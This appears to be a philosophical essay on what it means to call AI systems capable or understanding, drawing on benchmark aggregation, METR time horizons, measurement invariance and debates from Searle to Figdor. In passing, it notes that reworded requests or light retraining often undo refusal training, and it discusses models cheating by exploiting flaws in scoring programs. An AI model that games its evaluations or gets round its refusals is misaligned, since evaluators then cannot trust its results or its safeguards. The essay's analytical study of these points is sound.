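Most people take the last route when they average test scores. A weighted average means something only if we have a reason to treat a point in one task as worth a certain number of points in another, and this requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose chess has half the weight and writing and coding have a quarter each. The model beats the engine by about 61 to 50. If we mark coding out of 10 instead of 100 and keep the same weights, the model's coding score becomes 8.5, its total drops to about 42, and the engine wins. As *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* shows for human welfare, whether there is a good way to combine dimensions depends on what we can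 measure and compare across them.

### When the scales are of different types

The tasks may not even allow the same kind of measurement. Judges might only be able to rank essays from best to worst, which gives an *ordinal* scale. The number of coding problems solved is a *ratio* scale because it has a true zero, so we can say that one system solved twice as many as another. *Interval* scales, like Celsius, fall between these and let us compare differences but not ratios.

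Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which shows that no method of combining different types of scale satisfies a set of plausible conditions. We could try to avoid the problem by reducing every scale to a ranking, but that loses information about how much better one system is than another. Or we could turn each ranking into numbers, for instance by giving a system one point for every system it ranks above.

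Under this points system, two systems can swap places when others are added to the comparison, even if neither of the two has changed. In the original example, the engine gets one point for chess and the model gets one each for writing and coding, so the model leads by two to one. Suppose two newer general models are added that beat the old one at all three tasks but still lose to the engine at chess. The engine now gets three points for chess, because it beats all three models. The old model still gets only two, for beating the engine at writing and coding, so the engine leads by three to two.

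Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how a scale's type limits what we can do with it, so they don't conclude that overall comparisons are impossible. Their reply removes one reason to give up on such comparisons, but they don't offer a particular method for making them, and they doubt that one method would suit every concept.

### No answer, or a vague one?

Reasonable weightings may disagree about whether the model is more capable than the engine. One theory of adjectives, which the philosopher Hans Kamp helped develop, is based on all the acceptable ways of making a word precise. On this theory, one system is at least as capable as another if it counts as capable under every precise meaning that makes the other count as capable. Since some of these meanings favour chess and others favour writing, neither system would be at least as capable as the other.

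D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to say that one of the two systems is at least as capable as the other, but that the comparison is vague, so it can be indeterminate which. To support this, they imagine a series of people, each with a slightly healthier heart than the last. The first person is less healthy than Bill, who has better joints, and the last is at least as healthy as he is, but we can't find the exact point where this changes.

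The same happens if we improve the chess engine's writing and coding together, one point at a time. If the three tasks have equal weight, the engine matches the model overall when its writing and coding scores both reach 52.5. If chess gets a fifth of the weight, both scores have to reach 67.5. If both weightings are acceptable, an engine that scores 60 in both writing and coding is a borderline case of "more capable than the model", much as some people are borderline cases of "tall".

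### Are different weights different meanings?

A chess club might give chess nearly all the weight when judging how capable an AI system is, while an office might give it none. If the club secretary says "The engine is more capable" and the office manager says "The model is more capable", they may be using "capable" with one meaning in two contexts, or with two different meanings.

A contextualist thinks "capable" keeps the same meaning while the context supplies the weights, just as it supplies a comparison class for "tall". This fits D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account, in which context helps determine which aggregation functions are acceptable. Contextualism also explains why we can change the weights freely. The weight of chess could be 0.5, 0.51 or any other fraction, and no speaker has learned a separate meaning for each. In Liu's terms, this looks more like a rule than a conventional set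 of senses.

An ambiguity theorist can reply that new weights can reverse the order of the engine and the model, while a new comparison class only moves the line between tall and not tall, and Ann remains taller than Bob. If "more capable" ranks the same two systems in opposite orders, the theorist says, it must be measuring two different things. D'Ambrosio and Hedden report that Christopher Kennedy took a similar view of "large", treating it as having two senses with separate scales, one for a city's population and one for its area.

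But a reversed order doesn't prove ambiguity. A lamp can be to the left of a chair for me and to the right of it for someone facing me, though "left" has the same meaning for both of us. The ambiguity theorist also needs a new sense for each way of combining criteria. If "large" has one sense for population and another for area, someone who considers both equally needs a third, and someone who gives population slightly more weight needs a fourth. The contextualist therefore has the better explanation when people care about the same tasks and differ only in how much weight they give each one.

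The ambiguity theorist has a stronger case when the uses have no task in common. If the secretary cares only about chess and the manager only about writing and coding, they can say "capable at chess" and "capable at office work" and have nothing left to dispute. In that respect they are like two people who discover that one of them meant a river bank. But if the club and the office had to buy one system together, the argument would start again, because they would need to agree on how much weight to give each task.

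## What it means to call a system capable

The chess club and the office disagree about which tasks matter, but both assume they can tell whether a system is capable at a given task. That is harder than it looks, because a system can succeed by luck or from memory, and can fail at a task it is able to do.

### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have long explained human abilities with a conditional. On this view, Maria can swim if she would swim if she tried, so she can swim even while she is asleep on the sofa. The *conditional analysis of model abilities* applies the same idea to AI. In simplified form:

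A model can do X if and only if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries to do X.

The conditions include anything a tester can change around the model, such as the wording of a question or the tools available. A model that fails with one wording and succeeds with another can still have the ability, just as a person who can't read a page in the dark can still read. The word "reliably" excludes success by luck, since a program that prints random characters will eventually answer any chemistry question correctly, but nobody would say that it can do chemistry.

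The word "tries" in the conditional analysis rules out answers that are right by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "12" to whatever comes next, then asks for the sum of 5 and 7. The model gives the right answer without adding. On the conditional analysis, a model tries to add only if the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at adding. A tester can check this by changing the question. A model that is adding will change its answer if she replaces 7 with 8, but not if she writes "plus" instead of the plus sign. The model in the example still answers "12" when the sum is 13, so it wasn't trying to add.

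### Trying in an engine, a generator and an agent

A tester can move a rook to another square and see whether a chess engine changes its move, then rename the players and see whether the move stays the same. Different positions often have the same best move, so a relevant change, such as moving the rook, should alter the engine's move only when it alters the best move. An engine searches for a strong move in every legal position unless its owner has set it to play at a beginner's level. For an engine, then, "would reliably succeed if it tried" means much the same as "reliably succeeds".

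Many molecule generators sample at random, so they return different structures for the same request. The tester therefore has to compare batches. The batch should change if she names a different protein, but not if she lists the same properties in another order. A generator may also satisfy the request by coincidence, returning a known drug from its training data without having designed anything.

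An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it didn't try. Developers train general models to refuse harmful requests, and this mostly changes how often the models attempt such tasks. A cleverly worded request or a little further training often brings the harmful behaviour back. So a refusal is poor evidence that a model can't do what it was asked to do.

The same check works for all three systems, with differences of detail. We can describe it without mentioning a primary case, so by Aquinas's definition test, "try" in this thin sense is not analogical. The conditional analysis requires only this thin sense. "Capable at chess" can therefore mean the same thing for an engine and an agent even if "try", as we ordinarily use it of people, requires an intention that only people and perhaps some agents have.

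The analysis has trouble with a model that would never try, whatever it was asked. A person with an overwhelming fear of spiders might succeed in picking one up if she tried, but she can't bring herself to try, so we would hesitate to say that she can do it. Likewise, if a company could train a model so thoroughly that no request ever led it to attempt a phishing email, it might be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but that might not settle whether it can write one. One possible fix is to also require that the model have a real chance of trying. How large a chance is enough will depend on who has access to the model, since someone who can retrain it has more ways to make it try.

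### Range and competence

The International AI Safety Report defines a system's capabilities as the range of tasks it can perform and how competently it can perform them. This definition uses the word "can", so it needs something like the conditional analysis to explain what it is to be able to perform a task.

The definition applies in the same sense to a chess engine, a molecule generator and an agent. But as with the scores for chess, writing and coding, we can't use it to rank a competent system against a wide-ranging one until we decide how much weight to give competence and range.

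Neither account supplies a number. Testers have to choose a way of measuring success, and different ways may measure different things.

### Does every test define its own concept?

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it. We measure the length of a table with a ruler and the distance to a star with light and geometry. In Bridgman's view, these are strictly two concepts, and we call both "length" only for convenience. Philosophers call this view *operationalism*. If it is right, "capable" has a different meaning for each test we use to measure capability.

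Three definitions seem to support him. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average score on a kind of question stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies its definition to one problem at a time, and a model can reliably solve a problem only if its chance of success reaches a fixed bound. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions. A single failure shows little on that definition, since the wording may have been ambiguous or the grading software may have misread the answer.

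Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of a hundred four-option questions correctly, however a tester words them. Guessing would give 25%. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would count the capability as present. Under the definition in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, with the bound set at 80%, the model can't reliably solve any of them. Under the third definition, the model has a stable but weak pattern in this group of questions.

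Everyone agrees that the model succeeds 40% of the time, but Bridgman would count the three definitions of "capable" as three concepts. The first two definitions differ mainly in where they set the standard, and changing the standard doesn't change the meaning of "capable" any more than it changes the meaning of "tall". Bridgman's claim is harder to dismiss when two methods produce numbers on different scales.

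In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang replies to Bridgman that people can extend a concept to a new domain with a new method of measurement if it agrees with the old one wherever both work, and if its results fit whatever the concept already meant in the new domain. For example, a mercury thermometer can't measure very low or very high temperatures, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C and ordinary glass softens in a pottery kiln. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. Such agreement has to be tested, however. Wedgwood tried to link his clay scale to the mercury scale, and his figures for the melting points of metals turned out to be thousands of degrees Fahrenheit too high.

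Following Chang's reply, we can check whether two measures of capability agree on the systems to which both apply. Agreement would be evidence that they measure the same thing, but we can't get that evidence if no system can take both tests.

### Elo ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

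- *R_A* and *R_B* are the ratings of players A and B.
- The expected score counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 per game. This prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change it. A rating therefore has meaning only within the group of players who have met, directly or through common opponents.

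Chess engines now play mostly against other engines, but earlier ones played people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A chain of games therefore connects people with today's engines, which is the kind of overlap Chang asks for. The chain is weak where one side wins almost every game, because the size of the measured gap then depends on a handful of draws.

Websites also give language models ratings of this kind, based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The formula is much the same, but these ratings measure which answers people prefer, so the difference between a language model's rating and an engine's chess rating is meaningless. We can compare the two at chess if the language model also plays rated games against the engine.

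The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one number. It assigns a capability to each model, and a difficulty and a steepness to each test, and chooses the values that best fit the results:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the difficulty of the test.
- *s* is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability.

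On this index, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Few tests are useful for ranking both GPT-4 and Astra, because those easy enough for GPT-4 are usually too easy for Astra. Epoch places both on one scale with a statistical version of Chang's extension by overlap, using models released between them that took both easier and harder tests.

A chess engine can't join this chain, because it can't read the questions. If we entered a zero for every test, the formula's fit would keep improving as we lowered the engine's estimated capability, so there would be no best estimate. The engine is outside the domain the index measures, so the index doesn't show that its capability is low. Chess is the only task that both the engine and a language model can do.

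### Measuring ability in hours

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete tasks, most of them in software, and then has models attempt them. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The model may finish much faster.

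METR fits a logistic curve, which we can write as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

- *p* is the model's chance of success.
- *t* is how long the task takes a skilled person.
- *h* is the 50% horizon.
- *b* is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, is a useful past example. On METR's old set of tasks, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures are enough to find the slope. At 80%, p/(1 − p) is 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. From 27 to 289 minutes is log₂(289/27), or 3.42 doublings. So:

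b = 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405

Since e^(−0.405) is about two-thirds, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. For a task of 8 hours, or 480 minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.405 × log₂(289/480) = −0.297

p ≈ 0.43

The same curve gives the model's chance at other lengths.

| Human time for the task | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
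| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The model fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and succeeds at a third of 16-hour ones, so a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes does not mean that it can do every task up to that length and none longer. For a 99% success rate, the curve would give a horizon of about seven seconds, though a curve with only two adjustable numbers is unreliable so far from its middle.

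The choice of 50% or 80% can also reverse a ranking. A hypothetical rival could have a 50% horizon of two hours and odds of success that halve each time task length doubles. Its odds would be 4 to 1 at half an hour, so its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. Opus 4.5 would be ahead of this rival at 50% and slightly behind at 80%, because the two models' curves of success rate against task length cross. This can't happen with "tall", because each person has only one height.

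METR replaced its task set in January 2026, and Opus 4.5's time horizon on the new set was 320 minutes, about 11% longer than on the old one. This is encouraging by Chang's criterion, since the same model's results were similar on both sets. GPT-5 also scores higher than GPT-4 on both the ECI and METR's time horizon (214 minutes versus 3.5), but almost any test would rank them in that order.

Later models have reached the limit of what this method can measure. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR can't estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to half. In March 2026, METR also found that a modelling choice had inflated the figures for recent models by up to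 a fifth.

### When the number depends on what "can" covers

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a tester has to specify, including the task, the metric, the system's identity and its *operational context*, meaning its settings, tools, budget and means of access. Two results from 2026 show how much can depend on these choices.

METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol three time horizons in 2026, each based on a different way of scoring cheating, and did not regard any of them as robust. A model cheats when, for example, it exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. A tester can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cheats. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success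 and 57% if the tester leaves those runs out.

The conditional analysis seems to support discarding attempts in which a model cheats by attacking the scoring program, because the model isn't trying to do the task. But a model may cheat mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail, and discarding those attempts would then remove the hardest tasks from its record and make it look better than it is. An employer who wants the work done has good reason to count cheating as failure, while someone who studies how well models break into software might count it as success at a different task.

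GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on what counts as part of the system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. A model takes the test through a *harness*, the software that passes it each screen and returns its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for all models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model.

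Astra's two scores belong to two combinations of model and software. Whether the 99.9% shows what *Astra* can do depends on whether we treat the second harness as a condition, like good lighting for a reader, or as part of what solves the puzzles. Under the conditional analysis, a tester may choose conditions that suit each model, so the higher score counts if the harness doesn't supply the answers. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models because they face the same harness. What a model can do at its best and how it compares with others under the same conditions are different questions, but neither requires a new meaning of "capable".

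### Attempts at one scale for all systems

A system's percentage score on a test depends on both its ability and the difficulty of the questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by rating what each question demands, using 18 scales they wrote. Most of the scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, or branches of knowledge, such as natural science. Two cover how unusual the question is and how long the work takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A problem about what a character falsely believes might score 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

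GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings correlated with the agreed ratings of five people at 0.86 on average. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions in which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester filled the set with copies of the hardest questions, the percentage correct would fall below 40%, but the model's ability score would still be 4.3.

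The ratings also helped to predict which questions each model would get right. Zhou and colleagues measured how often a question the model answered correctly had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their predictor, based on the ratings, scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model they trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions scored 0.84 and 0.69. This suggests that the scales are still useful for predicting results on new benchmarks, though less so than on familiar kinds of question.

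*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Because each area is capped at 10%, being far better than people at mathematics can't make up for being unable to store new memories. A chess engine that beats every human would score almost nothing, because chess is not one of the areas.

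In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) apply the method of rated demands to jobs. They began with 18 capabilities and dropped two because their two AI raters, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated them differently. They merged the other 16 into eight because many demands nearly always occurred together. They then used results on 19,535 questions to estimate profiles for six models from Google and OpenAI. Separately, 410 employees chose the activities that mattered most in their work and divided 100 points among the capabilities each activity needs.

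All six models had similar profiles, strong in factual memory and language and weak in reasoning about objects out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 work activities, mainly because of better planning and control. But the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it a task required. The scores can therefore show that one model suits a job better than another, but not that either could do the job. Prunty and colleagues also point out that a level-4 demand on working memory need not equal a level-4 demand on understanding other minds, so nobody can use these scales to say that a model is better at remembering than at understanding people without further assumptions.

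### Measurement invariance

A common scale is useful only if a score means the same thing for everyone who has one. Psychologists call this condition *measurement invariance*. As *Position* (2025) explains, comparisons between populations are not valid without it. A simple model of a test is:

score on a question = starting point + weight × attribute + noise

The *attribute* is what the test is supposed to measure, such as reasoning ability. A question's *weight* is how strongly its score depends on the attribute, and its *starting point* is the expected score when the attribute is zero. Strong invariance requires each question to have the same weight and starting point in every group, while a weaker form requires only the same weight.

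Suppose two clinics weigh their patients, and one clinic's scale reads 2 kg too high. We can still compare how much weight patients lost at the two clinics, since the error cancels out. But if one patient at each clinic gets a reading of 80 kg, their true weights differ by 2 kg. In statistical terms, the two scales have equal weights but different starting points.

Prunty and colleagues faced a version of this problem. In their model, raising all of a system's capabilities and lowering its starting point by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. They tested how much this mattered by simulating 20 systems whose true capabilities they knew. When they estimated a separate starting point for each system, their estimates of its overall level had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true level. When they used one starting point for all the systems, the correlation rose to 0.98. They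 therefore used a shared starting point for the six real models. This choice is reasonable, but it assumes part of what measurement invariance requires. The simulation doesn't test that assumption, because they built the simulated systems to satisfy the same model. The shapes of the capability profiles don't depend on the assumption, since they recovered them equally well either way, so the shapes are safer evidence than comparisons of the models' overall levels.

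Zhou and colleagues estimate each model's abilities from its own results, so adding a new model to the study doesn't change the old scores. This stability doesn't show that the scores are invariant. To show that, someone would have to find two models with the same abilities and check whether they have the same chance of success on the same questions. The accurate predictions don't show invariance either, because Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. If a predictor trained on one model worked equally well for another with the same ability profile, that would be much better evidence.

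Invariance between AI and people is less certain still. The best-known failures come from tests of personality and attitudes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three language models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with statements and also with their opposites, and their answers didn't group into the five traits that the questionnaire finds in people. The answers still scored well on a common consistency check, so a tester who relied on it would have missed the problem. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and sometimes were the opposite of what that behavior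 showed.

Tests of ability have right answers, so a habit of agreeing with everything affects them less, and these results don't show that ability tests fail too. But many human tests are short and public, and a model may have seen the questions or close copies in training. Its score on a puzzle may then reflect recall, where a person's would reflect reasoning.

None of the three attempts shows that its scale measures the same thing in AI as in people. Zhou and colleagues tested only language models, and people only helped to check the ratings. Prunty and colleagues leave profiling human workers to future work. Hendrycks and colleagues do compare AI with a human standard, but they take their ten areas from research on people and assume that these also divide up AI's abilities well. A person with GPT-5's score of 57% on this scale might have quite different strengths.

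Narrow systems such as chess engines and molecule generators can't take these tests at all. A tester could still check for invariance on the tasks that narrow and general systems share. She could give a chess engine and a language model the same thousand positions and see whether the same ones are hard for both. Some positions will probably be hard for only one of them. A language model may lose track of the pieces in an unusual position, for example, while an engine never has trouble finding a legal move. The two could therefore earn the same rating but fail in different positions. "Capable at chess" would still mean able to play chess well in both cases, but a tester couldn't tell from the shared rating which positions each system is likely to play badly.

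## What it means to say that a system understands

A chess engine's rating shows how well it plays, but not whether it understands chess. In the 1970s, when machines did far less, computer scientists and philosophers were already arguing both about what machines can do and about what "understands" and "believes" mean.

### Thermostats and the Chinese room

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) proposed that we may apply a mental word such as "believes" to a machine if doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His simplest example is a thermostat, which can have three beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK) and has the goal that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about other subjects, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs.

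McCarthy admits that we can explain a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, but the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms. Describing thermostats this way also helps people find faults. When his house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether one thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or another wrongly believed that the water was. The cause was a stuck valve, which prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water.

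He was more careful with "understands". He said that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, but that we needn't add that it understands the concept of "too cold". To him, understanding seemed to involve knowing a body of facts, including general laws that can be used to answer questions. The chess programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. None could represent the thought that Black had a weak pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by attacking it. By this standard, those programs needed general knowledge of chess to understand it, and the ability to do other tasks would not have supplied that knowledge.

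Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a theory of the mind should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, so a theory that gives thermostats beliefs has failed. His main argument is a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. He uses the rules to work out which symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in, identifying them only by their shapes. The people outside send him stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's.

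1. A person could follow any program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding Chinese.
2. A computer that runs the program has nothing that the person in the room lacks.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Some of Searle's critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, accepted that the man wouldn't understand Chinese but denied that this means nothing in him does. He compared the man and the process he carries out to Mr Hyde and Dr Jekyll, who share one body, and argued that the process may understand Chinese if it meets certain other conditions.

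Searle agrees that people say a door "knows when to open", but he calls this a metaphor. Tools extend our purposes, so we naturally describe them with words for our own states of mind. This is close to extrinsic denomination, as when we call food healthy because it keeps people healthy. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English stories well, French ones less well and German ones less well still. But he says a computer's understanding is "zero", not partial like his understanding of German.

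Searle therefore applies the ordinary meaning of "understands" to machines, rather than a second literal one, and thinks the sentence "This computer understands the story" is false. McCarthy also uses the ordinary word but thinks such sentences can be true. They disagree about what the word refers to. For McCarthy it is a way of organising information that explains behaviour, and for Searle it is a state that brains produce through their physical and chemical powers. Neither thinks that the number of tasks a system performs changes the meaning. If the Chinese room argument works, it works for any program, so a general-purpose agent understands no more than a chess engine does.

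Programmers can also mislead themselves about what their programs do. McDermott, an AI researcher, criticized this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). *Reflections on "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity"* (2016) describes how programmers gave parts of their programs names like THINK, UNDERSTAND and DECIDE, and then credited the programs with those abilities. McDermott's remedy was to replace the names with meaningless ones and see whether the program still seemed impressive. *Truly Part of You* repeats one of his examples, in which a program records that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second label G1073, the program runs exactly as before but no longer seems to know anything about happiness.

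McDermott's test shows that a label is no evidence that a program understands, but it doesn't prove that the program lacks understanding. McCarthy's thermostat does fairly well on the test, because the state it enters when the room is cold turns on the heating whatever we call it.

### Literalism

Biologists now write that fruit flies decide, neurons have preferences and bacteria converse. The philosopher Carrie Figdor discusses such sentences in her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018) and in four blog posts summarising it. In one post, *1. The Problem*, she holds that scientists use these verbs literally and to refer to the same things in humans and non-humans, a view she calls literalism. She compares the change in psychology to the arrival of the periodic table, which gave chemists an objective way to decide what counts as a given substance. On this view, human decision-making is one case of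 decision-making, as human vision is one case of vision, and no longer sets the standard for the rest.

Literalism is a claim about what sentences like "Neurons have preferences" mean. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor allows that neurons may turn out to have no preferences, but the sentence would then be false in the same way as a false statement about a person's preferences. She doesn't claim that a fly's decision feels like ours, or that every mental word will survive in science.

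Her argument starts from mathematical models, which she sets out in *2. The Evidence*. Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model to describe how people choose between two options, such as whether two pictures match. It treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that stops when it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If the evidence starts halfway between the thresholds, then:

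chance of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−va/s²))

- *v* is the drift, or how fast evidence builds up for the correct option.
- *a* is the distance between the two thresholds.
- *s* is the amount of noise.

Suppose *v* and *s* are both 1. If *a* is 2, the choice is correct about 88% of the time. If *a* is 4, accuracy rises to 98%, but the average decision takes about two and a half times as long. The model thus explains why people who hurry make more mistakes.

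The equation isn't specific to people, and it turned out to fit fruit flies. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, describes how DasGupta and colleagues trained flies to choose the stronger of two smells. When the smells were more alike, the flies were slower and less accurate, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP took longer than normal flies to reach similar accuracy. In people, mutations in related genes are associated with disorders of speech and movement.

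Figdor reasons from such results in much the way that philosophers have argued that other people have minds:

1. My decision-making processes cause my choices.
2. One model describes my choices and those of others, including flies.
3. Either the model's terms refer to the same processes in the others as in me, or I am unique and they need a different interpretation.
4. The first hypothesis is better, because it explains all the cases.
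5. So the others probably make decisions too.

Her other main example is a model in which an animal learns from the difference between the reward it expects and the reward it gets. The model also fits the activity of certain neurons, so in her view the claim that a neuron expects something is literally true or false.

Figdor restricted her case to living things, but she wrote that the restriction was empirical and "may well be temporary given significant advances in artificial intelligence". The many advances since 2018 don't complete her argument by themselves, because neither of her main models is a model of understanding. Using her reasoning to show that an agent literally understands a request requires finding a model of understanding that fits people, then showing that it also fits the agent.

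### What a shared model proves

Drayson argues that a model can fit a new domain without showing that the things in it have the same property as the things the model was first used to describe. Engineers use equations for the flow of liquids to predict road traffic, because density and speed are related in a similar way in both, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. Drayson adds that other models of human decision-making describe how people set goals, recall options and weigh them up. Researchers haven't managed to apply these models to flies, which lack the necessary brain structures or reasoning skills, and she counts this as evidence against calling flies decision-makers.

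The same caution applies to machines. A chess engine usually plays better with more time, so it trades speed for accuracy as people do, but that is far too little to show that it makes decisions the way they do.

Another objection is that Figdor's argument assumes its conclusion. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, imagines a man who lives among people and perfect mechanical copies of people. The people all die, but he doesn't notice. He wrongly concludes that everyone around him has a mind, because that is the simplest explanation of why they behave as he does. Choosing the simplest explanation can help us work out *which* decision a creature is making once we accept that it makes decisions, but it can't show that the creature makes any. The fly experiment couldn't show this either, because it was designed to test whether a mutation affected the flies' decisions,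 not whether flies decide.

According to *Reply to Figdor* (García Rodríguez, 2020), Figdor replied that her case rests mainly on scientific practice and that the comparison with other minds only supports it. She argued that scientists extend models to new domains all the time and can't be blamed for assuming that a fly is doing something cognitive. García Rodríguez answers that he isn't blaming the scientists. Figdor is asking whether "decides" applies to flies, which the scientists never were, so she can't simply adopt their assumption.

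This objection succeeds against anyone who offers the shared model as proof. But people who reserve "decides" for humans need a reason too. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor makes this point against the rival view she takes most seriously, that "decides" refers to something different, and usually inferior, when we use it of non-humans. She asks what justifies that distinction, other than our habit of treating ourselves as the standard.

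Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, argues that most uses of psychological words for non-humans extend senses the words already had, and that these senses may be about behaviour only. We might say that a colleague "prefers the window seat" when we mean only that she usually takes it. If "prefers" has this thin sense for people, a biologist can use it of a plant without claiming that plants have the mental states we have when we weigh up two seats. Figdor (2020), in *Why literalism is still the best game in town*, concluded that the exchange with her critics had strengthened literalism.

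If Machery is right, "The agent understands English" could be true in a thin sense, meaning only that the agent responds suitably. But we need evidence that this sense exists. A colleague who usually takes the window seat might do so because the other chairs are broken, and if we learned this, we would say that she doesn't prefer it after all. That suggests her behaviour was only evidence of a preference.

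In *Pieces of Mind*, a review of the book, Smortchkova raises a different doubt. A "decision" in the drift-diffusion model is already very different from an ordinary decision, such as changing jobs. Scientists may have extended a technical sense of the word from people to flies without changing its everyday sense. In that case, literalism could be right about the language of biology journals but tell us little about what a customer means by "The chatbot understood me".

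Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an option that Figdor omits. A non-human capacity might differ from the human one and still be fully cognitive, without being a weaker version of it. The human case needn't come first, either. Donald Griffin discovered echolocation in bats, and researchers only later found reason to think that people can do it too, though in a different way. On this view, an AI system could have its own kind of understanding, different from ours but not inferior to it. That would count against both literalism and analogy, since analogy requires one primary case.

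### What people mean when they say it of robots

Whether ordinary words have thin senses depends partly on how ordinary speakers use them, which experiments can help to show. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), Justin Sytsma and Machery described a simple robot that picked out a red box and, in another scene, received an electric shock. People without training in philosophy tended to say that the robot saw red but did not feel pain. Philosophers tended to say that it did neither. Philosophers who think that seeing obviously requires experience may therefore be reporting their own use of "see" rather than everybody's.

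In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer asked people about deception by a human or a robot. They were about as willing to call the robot's statement a lie as the human's. They also said the robot intended to deceive, and they blamed it about as much as the human. This is evidence against a thin sense of "lie", in which the word means only that the robot produced a false sentence, because people using it that way would have no reason to attribute an intention to the robot or to blame it.

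The evidence is limited, because both experiments used short invented stories. A reader may treat a robot in a story as a character, as they would a talking fox in a fable. Neither study tested "understands", which people might use differently from "sees" and "lies". The studies do show that many speakers will apply words like "sees" and "lies" to machines without feeling that they are joking or using the words in a different sense.

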